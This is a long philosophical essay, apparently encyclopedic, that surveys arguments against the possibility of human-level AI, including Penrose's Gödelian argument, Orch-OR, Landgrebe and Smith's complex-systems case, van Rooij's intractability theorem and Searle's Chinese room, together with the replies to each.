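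Penrose finds that far-fetched. He argues that if the algorithm consisted of axioms and rules, each would seem obviously valid to us, so we could see that the whole was sound. Chalmers replies that a simulated brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians could construct an equivalent list, but its rules might be as hard to understand as the brain itself. Penrose also doubts that evolution could have produced an algorithm able to handle advanced set theory, which was no use to our ancestors. He thinks that evolution favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computational. But a computational ability to learn and reason about many subjects would have been just as useful to our ancestors.

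Another argument in the book does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm. Chalmers, who thinks most commentators missed it, sets it out roughly like this:

1. Suppose that all my methods of mathematical proof amount to some formal system *F*. For short, "I am *F*".
2. I know that my methods are sound. So if I am *F*, then *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, which consists of *F* plus the statement "I am *F*".
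3. Sound systems are consistent, so on this supposition I can see that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *F*′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But on this supposition I have only the resources of *F*′, because I am *F* and have added the statement that I am.
6. *F*′ therefore both can and cannot establish the sentence. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*, and the same goes for every other formal system.

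Chalmers, developing an idea from Daryl McCullough, attributes the contradiction to the claim that I know my methods are sound. Suppose I am certain that I will never be certain of anything false, and I consider the sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence". If I became certain of it, it would be false. I am certain that this can't happen, so I conclude that I will never be certain of the sentence. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so now I am certain of it, and I have contradicted myself.

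Chalmers also gives a formal version. Let B(*A*) mean "I am certain of *A*", and let ⊥ stand for a contradiction. Gödel's method provides a sentence *S* for which

*S* ↔ ¬B(*S*)

If I can follow simple logic and know what I am certain of, I can prove that B(*S*) implies B(⊥). If I am also certain of ¬B(⊥), meaning that I never believe a contradiction, I can deduce ¬B(*S*), which is equivalent to *S*. I am now certain of *S*, so I can also deduce B(*S*), which contradicts ¬B(*S*). The argument does not assume that I am a computer. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot be completely certain of it.

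Penrose (1996) replied in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* that his argument needs certainty only about statements that a particular computation never halts. For example, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes means that a computer searching for an exception would never stop. "I will never be certain of this sentence" is not generally a statement of this kind. Penrose imagines a being that asserts all the true statements of this kind and nothing else. Such a being could trust itself completely without falling into Chalmers's paradox.

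This is a good answer to the general paradox, but Penrose's imaginary being is not computable, because no program can identify every computation that never halts. The paradox returns for a program that knows its own code, because "This program will never assert this sentence" is a claim that a computation never halts, namely a search for that sentence through everything the program asserts. So either people are not programs, or people who learned which program they were could no longer be certain that their methods were sound. It seems quite reasonable that they would lose that certainty, since someone who found out that all their mathematical beliefs came from a particular billion-line program might well wonder whether it had a bug.

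Mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match, and eleven years later Percy Heawood showed that the proof was wrong. Penrose regards such errors as correctable deviations from an ideal of mathematical understanding, and asks how mathematicians could come close to a non-computable ideal if they were only computers. But programs can come close to such ideals too. No program can determine for every program whether it halts, but existing software determines this correctly for many programs that people actually write. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes a review by McCullough, who agrees with Penrose that we can't write down our own reasoning as a formal system and be absolutely certain that it is sound. McCullough takes this to be a limit on how well we can reason about ourselves,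 not an advantage over computers.

### Quantum collapse in microtubules

If human thought is not computable, some process in the brain is not computable either. Penrose does not think known physics includes such a process. In Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, he says that a computer could do a lot of what the brain does, but conscious understanding depends on physics that nobody has yet discovered.

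His proposal is about quantum superposition, in which a particle is in a combination of states, such as being here and being there. When physicists measure the particle they find it in only one place, and standard quantum mechanics gives the probability of each result. Penrose thinks that superpositions also collapse on their own, because of gravity, after a time of roughly

*τ* ≈ *ħ* / *E*_G

Here *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, and *E*_G is a gravitational energy that depends on how differently mass is arranged in the two states. Collapse happens sooner when the difference is greater. He also conjectures that the outcome is not simply random and that no algorithm could calculate it.

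Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man* reports that Stuart Hameroff, of the University of Arizona, wrote to Penrose about the internal skeleton of cells while Penrose was working on *Shadows of the Mind*. This skeleton includes hollow protein tubes called microtubules. Penrose and Hameroff later proposed that superpositions build up in the microtubules of neurons, that the cell's chemistry helps organise them, and that their collapse affects what the neurons do. They called this theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch-OR.

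The main physical objection is decoherence. When a system in superposition interacts with its surroundings, even by bumping into a single molecule, it quickly starts to behave as if it were in one state or the other. Engineers work hard to prevent this in quantum computers, often by cooling and shielding them, but the brain is warm and wet. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) calculates how long superpositions could last in the brain, for both firing neurons and disturbances travelling along microtubules. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński) disputes the microtubule figure.

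| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Decoherence in neurons and microtubules (Tegmark) | 10^−20 to 10^−13 |
| Decoherence in microtubules, revised (Hagan and colleagues) | 10^−5 to 10^−4 |
| The same, with help from a surrounding protein gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10^−2 to 10^−1 |
| Relevant brain activity (Tegmark) | 10^−3 to 10^−1 |

Tegmark calculated that even the longest-lasting superposition would disappear ten billion times too soon to affect the fastest of these brain processes. Hagan and colleagues replied that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition and used the wrong electrical properties. They added that energy from the cell's metabolism might hold off decoherence, much as a laser avoids it at room temperature. *Quantum Models of Mind* notes that Hagan and colleagues accept Tegmark's result for whole neurons. It also lists decoherence times for microtubules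 of 10^−9 seconds if charged atoms cause the disturbance and 10^−16 seconds if polar molecules do, so the estimate depends heavily on the model.

Still, the revised figure of 10^−4 seconds is ten times too short, and only the protein gel makes it long enough. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) agrees with Tegmark and considers large-scale superpositions in the brain very implausible. The physicist Stanley Klein raised a different difficulty. Penrose accepts that neurons fire according to classical physics, but has not identified any change at a synapse that only quantum effects could cause.

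Finding long-lived superpositions in microtubules would answer Tegmark's objection, but it would not show that thought is not computable, because an ordinary computer can simulate standard quantum mechanics, though slowly. Penrose also needs the collapses to follow a pattern that no program could produce. Experiments could not show this directly, because for any finite list of results, there is a program that prints it. Physicists would need a well-tested theory of collapse that implied such a pattern, and they do not have one.

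### Infinitely precise machines

In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing described a Turing machine with an added component, which he called an oracle, that answers questions no ordinary Turing machine can answer. He did not say how an oracle might work. Copeland uses these machines in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* to criticise several popular views about minds and computers. The machines show that a process no Turing machine can compute could still be mechanical.

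One suggestion for a physical oracle is a quantity with infinitely many exact digits. If all programs were numbered, there would be a number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't. A rod of exactly that length in metres would encode whether each program halts. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that artificial neural networks could compute things that Turing machines can't if the strengths of their connections were infinitely precise. Voltages in the brain vary continuously, so perhaps the brain can also do this.

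Noise makes this very unlikely. After about 33 binary digits, the next digit of the rod's length would correspond to a distance smaller than an atom, and the atoms at the end of the rod are always vibrating. An ordinary program could store 33 answers in a table. Averaging many measurements would help, but each extra digit requires halving the error, which takes four times as many measurements, so twenty extra digits would take about a trillion times as many. A neuron would hold even fewer digits than the rod. If its voltage varied over 100 millivolts and noise blurred it by a tenth of a millivolt, it would have about a thousand distinguishable levels, or ten binary digits. Nobody could make the special rod without already knowing its digits, or recognise one that turned up by chance.

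### Consciousness as a cause

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue from consciousness instead of mathematics. They think consciousness belongs to physical systems that maintain themselves, as living things do through their metabolism. Computation, in their view, is only a description that an observer applies to a physical process, so it has no causal power of its own. They conclude that if consciousness affects what people do, a system that only computes could never do everything a conscious person can, and computation alone could not produce AGI.

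The argument depends on the premise that consciousness affects behaviour, and Bishop and Nasuto say only that it might. Even if it does, a program might be able to imitate the effect. As Searle said, a simulated storm makes nobody wet. A simulated calculator still gives real answers, though, because an answer is only a signal. The conclusion follows only if consciousness affects people's answers in a way that no computable process could reproduce.

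Besides Orch-OR, Bishop and Nasuto describe two other theories of how consciousness might act on the brain. The first, from the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles, starts from the fact that a synapse releases its chemical signal only some of the time. Eccles proposed that a non-physical mind chooses among the outcomes that physics allows, without adding energy. In the second, Tom Froese's "irruption theory", consciousness similarly acts where physics leaves several futures open. Both theories face a dilemma. If the mind's choices match the probabilities that physics predicts, with no further pattern, a random number generator could replace them. If they don't, neuroscientists should in principle be able to detect the difference, and nobody has.

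Bishop and Nasuto also appeal to mathematical work by the biologist Robert Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie. Living things make and repair their own parts, and Rosen and Louie argue that no collection of mechanisms can be organised this way. Even if they are right, their argument concerns how a system keeps itself going, not which tasks it can do. Bishop and Nasuto accept that language models can already reason, translate and summarise, and they do not conclude that any particular task will always be beyond a computer.

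### Artefacts that use the same physics

None of these critics rules out the weak conclusion, that some artefact could match human abilities. Lucas allowed that people might one day build a system of "valves and relays" so complicated that it had a mind of its own, though he would have refused to call it a machine. Penrose told Times Higher Education that if people knew how to harness the right physical process, they could in principle build a genuinely intelligent device, and that it might not even be biological. Bishop and Nasuto accept that an artificial system with the right physical organisation might be conscious.

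Someone who denies the weak conclusion on dualist grounds must hold that something non-physical changes what the brain does, that people could not do some cognitive tasks without it, and that no artefact could either have it or imitate its effects. The last claim needs its own argument because, as Chalmers notes, people might be able to emulate or create even a non-physical process. Parents, after all, produce new minds by physical means. Such a dualist must also predict that molecule-by-molecule duplicates of people, such as the duplicate of the tax accountant, would be unable to do some of the work that the originals can do.

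## The view that a physical brain still cannot be matched

Some critics accept that the brain is wholly physical and do not claim that it does anything uncomputable, but still think nobody could build a machine to match it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a brain or of the world around it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that a suitable program exists, but argue that finding it by learning from human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time.

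Both views go back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people cope with everyday situations mostly through skill and a sense of what is relevant, not by applying rules to stored facts. A good waiter notices which table is getting impatient without following a rule about impatience. Dreyfus doubted that programmers could ever write down all this background knowledge. He was mainly criticizing software with hand-written rules, so his objection applies only partly to programs that learn from examples. The newer critics' arguments also cover programs that learn. Landgrebe and Smith, for instance, say that people use practical skills unconsciously, and that nobody could ever collect the data to train a machine in them.

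### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith contrast logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, with complex systems. The parts of a complex system affect one another, its behaviour depends on context, and it can develop in new ways, so no fixed set of variables describes all its possible states. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their earlier book roughly like this:

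1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. To do that, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can make a mathematical model that predicts a complex system well enough.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Faster computers would not help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has. Landgrebe and Smith do accept that partial models of complex systems exist, including language models, which they grant get syntax mostly right.

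They also use "complex system" very broadly, and in October 2026 they applied the term to all organisms and all of inanimate nature. That includes the solar system, and astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. A system can therefore be complex in this sense and still predictable enough for many purposes, so the argument needs another reason to think that models of human abilities will never be good enough.

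### Ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith find that further reason in ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. For a quantity *X*(*t*) that varies over time, this means

lim_(*T*→∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀^*T* *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

The left side is the average of *X* over one endless history, and E[*X*] is its average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it 10,000 times will get an average near 3.5, and so will 10,000 people who roll once each. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. As long as the bottle isn't heated or shaken, each molecule is equally likely over time to be anywhere in it.

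For a non-ergodic process, they borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average over all players, called the ensemble average, is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the players' average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds and lose the other half. One win and one loss turn $100 into $150 and then $90. The growth factor per round over time is therefore

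√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,150 on average, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven comes out ahead. A few enormous winners account for the high average.

The gamble is a good warning against using an average over many people to predict what will happen to one of them, but it is easy to model with two numbers and a coin. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it is much simpler than real complex systems, which they think lack recurring patterns. In that case, the lack of recurring patterns would make these systems impossible to model, rather than non-ergodicity itself. Human life has plenty of recurring patterns, such as sleeping at night and putting the subject before the verb in most English sentences.

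### From averages to machine learning

Landgrebe and Smith say that ergodicity matters to machine learning. During training, a program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on a set of examples, in the hope that it will also make few errors on new cases. Statistical theory supports this hope only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in training. Landgrebe and Smith say that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so new cases will always include some that the training distribution did not cover. If so, low error in training does not guarantee low error on new cases.

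Non-ergodicity is different from a change of distribution, however. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and then tosses it forever. Across many such games half the tosses are heads, but in any one game the share settles near 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. It is also very easy to learn, because after ten tosses a program could almost always identify the coin. Its predictions would become unreliable only if someone swapped the coin, which would be a change of distribution.

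Such changes are common and do cause failures. British visitors to France look the wrong way before crossing the road because they are used to cars driving on the left. But they usually adjust within days, because nearly everything else about roads is the same. A learner that loses its statistical guarantee may still succeed, and people have no such guarantee either.

Landgrebe and Smith apply similar reasoning to the universal approximation theorems. In 1989, George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorems do not show that training will find the right network, do not cover open-ended inputs, and assume a fixed function to approximate. The point about training is fair, since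 the theorems concern only what a network can represent. The assumption of a fixed function is less of a problem than it seems, because a single function can correctly answer "yes" to a question on Monday and "no" on Tuesday if its input includes what happened in between.

### Three objections to simulating a brain

Supporters of the argument from the brain can also appeal to Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that this principle is a conjecture. They add that nobody could supply the data for such a simulation, and that even an exact simulation would not predict an open environment.

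The objection about data is more specific to brains. To simulate a quantum system, a computer needs the system's starting state and its Hamiltonian, the mathematical description of its energy that determines how it changes. A brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith are very probably right that nobody could get the equations and measurements for a brain. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to simulate a particular brain particle by particle, but, as Landgrebe and Smith accept, it does not make the simulation impossible in principle.

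The objection about an open environment undermines the conclusion it is meant to support. According to the objection, an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, so it would not solve the problem of forecasting the world. But a radiologist's brain also follows only one trajectory and cannot forecast the world, and the radiologist can still read scans. A simulation that reproduced that trajectory and received the same scans could read them too.

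### Whether a perfect model is necessary

Rapaport's main reply is that AGI does not need a perfect model of the brain. Human ability covers a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. Most AI researchers aim for a system that gets similar results, not one that reproduces the brain's inner workings.

He also points out that "cannot" can mean either that something is provably impossible or that nobody yet knows how to do it. Mathematicians cannot write a program that determines for every program whether it halts, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. People before Newton and Leibniz could not do calculus, but only because nobody had invented it. Landgrebe and Smith claim the first kind of impossibility, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. They often write that complex systems are beyond any "known" or "existing" type of model, which leaves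 room for new ones. To rule these out, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would come. Their doubts are evidence that the problem is hard, but eminent physicists can be wrong about future mathematics. Rapaport adds that Landgrebe and Smith cite a textbook that describes complex systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

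Landgrebe and Smith could answer that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail because, as they say in their book, its results diverge exponentially from reality. Rapaport takes this to mean that a complete model might need an exponential amount of computation, but how fast a model's errors grow is a separate matter from how long it takes to run. Weather forecasts are a better test of the claim. Their errors do grow very quickly, and a forecast for a particular afternoon next month is almost worthless. Forecasters deal with this by starting again from new measurements several times a day. Similarly, a driver can't predict the traffic on a long journey, but only has to anticipate the next few seconds and then look at the road again.

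Landgrebe and Smith write that a computer with an inadequate model of language might respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport replies that a person under pressure might do the same, and that people also act on partial models of the world. He also suggests that partial models may be necessary, because anyone who tried to take everything into account would be unable to act. A balloonist, for example, is helped more by knowing the temperature of the gas than the positions of its atoms.

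This reply shows that a machine could match people despite making mistakes, but not that it would make few enough. If emergency operators mishandle one call in a thousand, a machine that mishandles one in ten is not at human level. Only tests of actual systems can show how good a partial model is. Rapaport does not expect the statistical training behind language models to be enough on its own. He thinks it might need to be combined with explicitly programmed common sense, or that people might have to raise a machine from "childhood" in human society, as Turing suggested in 1950.

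### Whether matching people means predicting them

Rapaport writes that Landgrebe and Smith think an emulation of the brain has to predict the brain's behaviour. But a machine can match a person's work without predicting what that person would do, just as a new doctor can take over a village practice without knowing what the old one would have prescribed.

Some tasks do involve predicting other people. A negotiator has to guess how low the other side will go, and a teacher has to guess which step a pupil has misunderstood. But people make these guesses roughly and are often wrong, even about people they know well. To match them at these tasks, a machine would have to guess about as well as they do, which is much easier than modelling the other person's brain.

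Landgrebe and Smith think conversation is especially hard for machines because the context and the speakers' intentions keep shifting. People face this difficulty too, and they get around it by asking what the other person meant. A machine can also ask, and base its next answer on the reply.

Prediction matters more if the aim is to build a living thing from its parts. Landgrebe and Smith, quoted by Rapaport, say that people could not engineer an organism because they would first need adequate models of all the parts essential to its survival. If this were right, it would count against even the weak conclusion that some artefact could match human abilities. But people can copy things they do not understand. A locksmith can duplicate a key without knowing which lock it opens, and engineers could assemble a duplicate of an accountant from a record of where the molecules go, without predicting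 what the accountant will do next. People can also build things whose behaviour they cannot fully calculate, such as steam engines, which Rapaport points out are among Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems beyond complete mathematical analysis.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

Van Rooij and colleagues make a more precise argument, because they state the engineer's task as a mathematical problem. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce human-like AI by machine learning under much better conditions than any real engineer has. Her data has no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A program that would meet her goal is also sure to exist.

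Each piece of data is a pair made up of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it, *b*. A string of *n* zeros and ones describes the situation, so *n* measures how complex situations can be. For each situation, some set *B*_*s* of the possible behaviours *B* counts as human-like. Dr. Ingenia's task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*_*s*] ≥ |*B*_*s*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

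The left side is the probability that the program behaves in a human-like way in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour would be human-like. If one behaviour in four is human-like, for example, the program has to choose a human-like behaviour slightly more than 25% of the time.

"Slightly" only requires the margin *ε*(*n*) to be non-negligible, meaning at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. With *d* = 2 and situations of 1,000 bits, a margin of one in a million is enough. Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is non-negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that the task is still intractable, meaning that every learning method will need resources that grow explosively as *n* increases.

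### How the proof works

The proof starts from another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. It is guaranteed that either a fast program of at most *k* bits predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which.

In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these possibilities apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as giant sudoku puzzles, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about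 10^30.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast method solves Dr. Ingenia's task.
2. Take any source from Perfect-vs-Chance and give its pairs to the method, treating *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour. Set the limit on program length to *k*.
3. Test the resulting program on new pairs from the same source.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
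5. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly have found one that beats chance by a detectable margin. If no program can beat chance, the best score will be close to 50%.
6. The score therefore reveals which possibility is true, and does so quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

The last step needs an assumption, because nobody has proved that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) gives the usual assumptions as P ≠ NP and NP ⊄ BPP. The first means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. The second means that some of these problems can't be solved quickly even by a method that makes random choices and is occasionally wrong. Most computer scientists believe both. The proof needs the second because steps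 3 to 5 rely on random samples.

The theorem does not count against the claim that advanced AI is physically possible. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thought is a kind of computation, and their result holds even if the program Dr. Ingenia is looking for would run fast on an ordinary computer. They conclude that she could not find it in any realistic amount of time, so whatever AI companies produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

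### Whether the theorem is about people

The main objection comes from *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). Dr. Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives her method data from any source that a computer could sample from quickly, whether or not the data resemble human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail completely on such data. It then could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not reach its contradiction.

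Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no fast method can learn from every such source. Their proof leaves open whether a fast method can learn from a particular one.

Guerzhoy shows how much the proof leaves out by applying it to pictures instead of human behaviour. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would imply that learning from examples whether a picture is brighter or darker than mid-grey is intractable, yet a program can learn this almost at once. The reasoning would apply equally to recognising the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks learned to do well in 2012.

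Human behaviour is also highly structured. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and a letter consists mostly of real words. Learning methods can use this structure, as networks with local connections use the structure of pictures. *counting arguments and ai*, a blog post by segyges, makes the same point more generally about the problems people want to solve.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes almost everything, since someone with enough paper and patience can carry out any algorithm, including one that encrypts messages. A learner that saw only the original and encrypted messages, and never the key or the working, might well be unable to learn the connection. Guerzhoy answers that this would be an unnatural thing to ask of a learner, as people could not learn a good cipher that way either. They learn to use one because somebody gives them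 the instructions and the key, and an engineer can give those to a machine.

Guerzhoy also considers the reply that the proof covers only sources a computer could sample from quickly, a restriction van Rooij has pointed out. The restriction does not help much, because a computer can quickly produce scrambled data that nobody could learn from and that look nothing like human behaviour. To complete the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that learning it in particular is hard. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning it is easy.

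Guerzhoy's objection has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest repeat the original conclusion and write that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. Its main text does not discuss the objection. As things stand, the objection seems to refute the claim that human-like AI has been proved intractable, though human behaviour could still be hard to learn for some other reason.

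Even if someone repaired the proof, it would be hard to derive a date from it. Intractability describes how quickly the required computation grows as situations become more complex. It doesn't establish how much computation is needed for the situations people deal with, whose complexity is limited because a person takes in only so much information in a lifetime. The theorem is also about learning from samples of behaviour, so it does not cover copying a brain's structure. And advanced AI need not imitate people. A chess program, for example, can become superhuman by playing against itself, without using any human games.

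Van Rooij and colleagues say that their theorem explains why AI systems seem human-like in casual tests and much less so in rigorous ones. But the theorem concerns programs that do barely better than chance. A system could differ from people in thousands of ways and still do much better than chance, so finding such differences does not confirm the theorem. Language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. The computation needed could still grow explosively at some greater complexity, but this success suggests that human writing is not among the sources that programs cannot learn.

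### Children and evolution

Both arguments have to be consistent with how children learn. A child learns to speak, read, joke and do arithmetic in an unpredictable world, from a limited number of examples. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours by the age of eighteen, roughly the electricity a small household uses in a year. If learning human behaviour were intractable for every learner, children could not do it.

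Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children inherit brains already suited to learning language and getting on with other people, so evolution may have done most of the search before they were born. This is reasonable, but it implies that the right starting point can make human behaviour learnable. Engineers would then need to find a good enough starting point, and the theorem does not show that they can't.

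Evolution produced the human brain without foresight. Guerzhoy argued in 2026 that anyone who thinks a physical process cannot tractably produce beings with human-level language must accept either that P = NP or that the appearance of such beings on Earth was exponentially unlikely. In the second case, we observe the event only because we would not be here otherwise. He thinks it is more sensible to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck.

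There are other ways out of this dilemma. A problem can be intractable in general and still have easy cases, as Guerzhoy's own objection to the theorem implies. A single hard case may also be solvable with enormous resources, and evolution had a planet full of animals and hundreds of millions of years. Evolution also didn't have to match a target, because human behaviour is whatever it happened to produce. Children are better evidence on this point because they do have a target, as when a child in Lisbon has to learn Portuguese and not just any language.

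Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain copes with non-ergodic processes, and define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to them "without any preparation". They could instead answer that children and evolution succeed because they are not computers and do not need mathematical models, whereas a computer can do nothing without one. If so, children are evidence for the weak conclusion, that some artefact could match human abilities, but not for the strong conclusion about digital computers.

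This answer requires a sharp difference between what a brain learns and what a computer acquires by training. Nobody writes down equations for language before training a language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output improves, and Landgrebe and Smith call the result a huge implicit model. They hold that such models will always be too incomplete, but they do not identify a point beyond which the models cannot improve. The brain is also prepared, in the ordinary sense, by childhood and a long evolutionary history. If that preparation is enough for a world that never exactly repeats itself, then the world must be regular enough for a physical system to learn from, and Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why a computer could not learn from it too.

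## The view that a machine could do every task without thinking

Someone can accept that a machine could do everything people do and still deny that it would think. Unlike Lucas, Penrose, and Landgrebe and Smith, philosophers who hold this view don't have to name something that computers will fail to do. They say a computer could translate contracts and diagnose illnesses as well as any human and still understand nothing, just as a thermostat controls the heating without wanting the room to be warm. If they are right, advanced AI may well be possible, but "intelligence" is the wrong word for what it has.

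### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program could work out that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this wasn't in the text. Some AI researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

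Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing a program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People pass in more Chinese characters, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back. He recognises them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the characters coming in are a story and questions about it, or that the ones he passes out are the answers. With practice and a good enough rulebook, he answers as well as a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand the story.

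Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it would have nothing that he lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his case against what he called "strong AI" roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
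3. So strong AI is false.

The argument assumes that the answers are perfect, so it gives no reason to doubt that a program could do any particular task. Searle also thought that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, and he allowed that an artefact with a different chemistry might think too. He considered this a question for experiment, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He denied only that running a program could be enough by itself for thinking.

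### Whether something else in the room understands

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the notes and the batches of characters, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, he argued, and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

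The philosopher David Cole argued that if anyone understood the Chinese conversations, it would be someone other than Searle, even if Searle ran the rules in his head. If someone asked in Chinese about breakfast, the answer would not describe Searle's breakfast. The same program might also converse in Korean, with different memories, and deny knowing any Chinese. Cole also imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious. Because no neuron understood English, each would wrongly think it absurd that together they could.

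Searle objected that the systems reply begs the question, because its only reason for saying the system understands is that the system gives good answers. By the same reasoning, he said, his stomach would understand things, since one can describe digestion as information processing. The stomach is a poor comparison because it can't hold a conversation, but he is right that good answers can't prove understanding if the dispute is over whether they do. The systems reply shows only that Searle's ignorance of Chinese leaves open whether the whole system understands anything.

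The scale of the work is another reason to distrust intuitions about the room. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers typically does about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. Someone who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years to write the first word. It is therefore hard to know how far to trust anyone's intuition about a man who has memorised the whole procedure.

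Other critics accept that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but think a robot might. People learn what a hamburger is by seeing, holding and eating one, and a computer with cameras and arms could connect the word to the thing in a similar way. Searle replied that he could be inside the robot too. Some of the characters he receives would come from a camera, and some of those he passes out would move an arm, but he would see only more characters. This answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because Searle again considers only whether the man understands.

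Searle gave a similar answer about brain simulation. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, where each connection matched a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The right answers come out of the pipes, but Searle insisted that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. Someone can accept this and still believe that a simulation of a person's brain would do all of that person's work.

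### A machine that only looks things up

The philosopher Ned Block described a simpler machine in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation up to some fixed length. When a person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any typed test of that length, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Any intelligence in its answers would be that of the people who wrote the list.

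Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 1,000-word exchanges is

10,000^1,000 = (10^4)^1,000 = 10^4000

Most of these are gibberish, but the list would still be enormous without them. Suppose only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, the person types half the words, and the machine stores just one reply to anything the person might type. The list would need about 10^500 conversations, vastly more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

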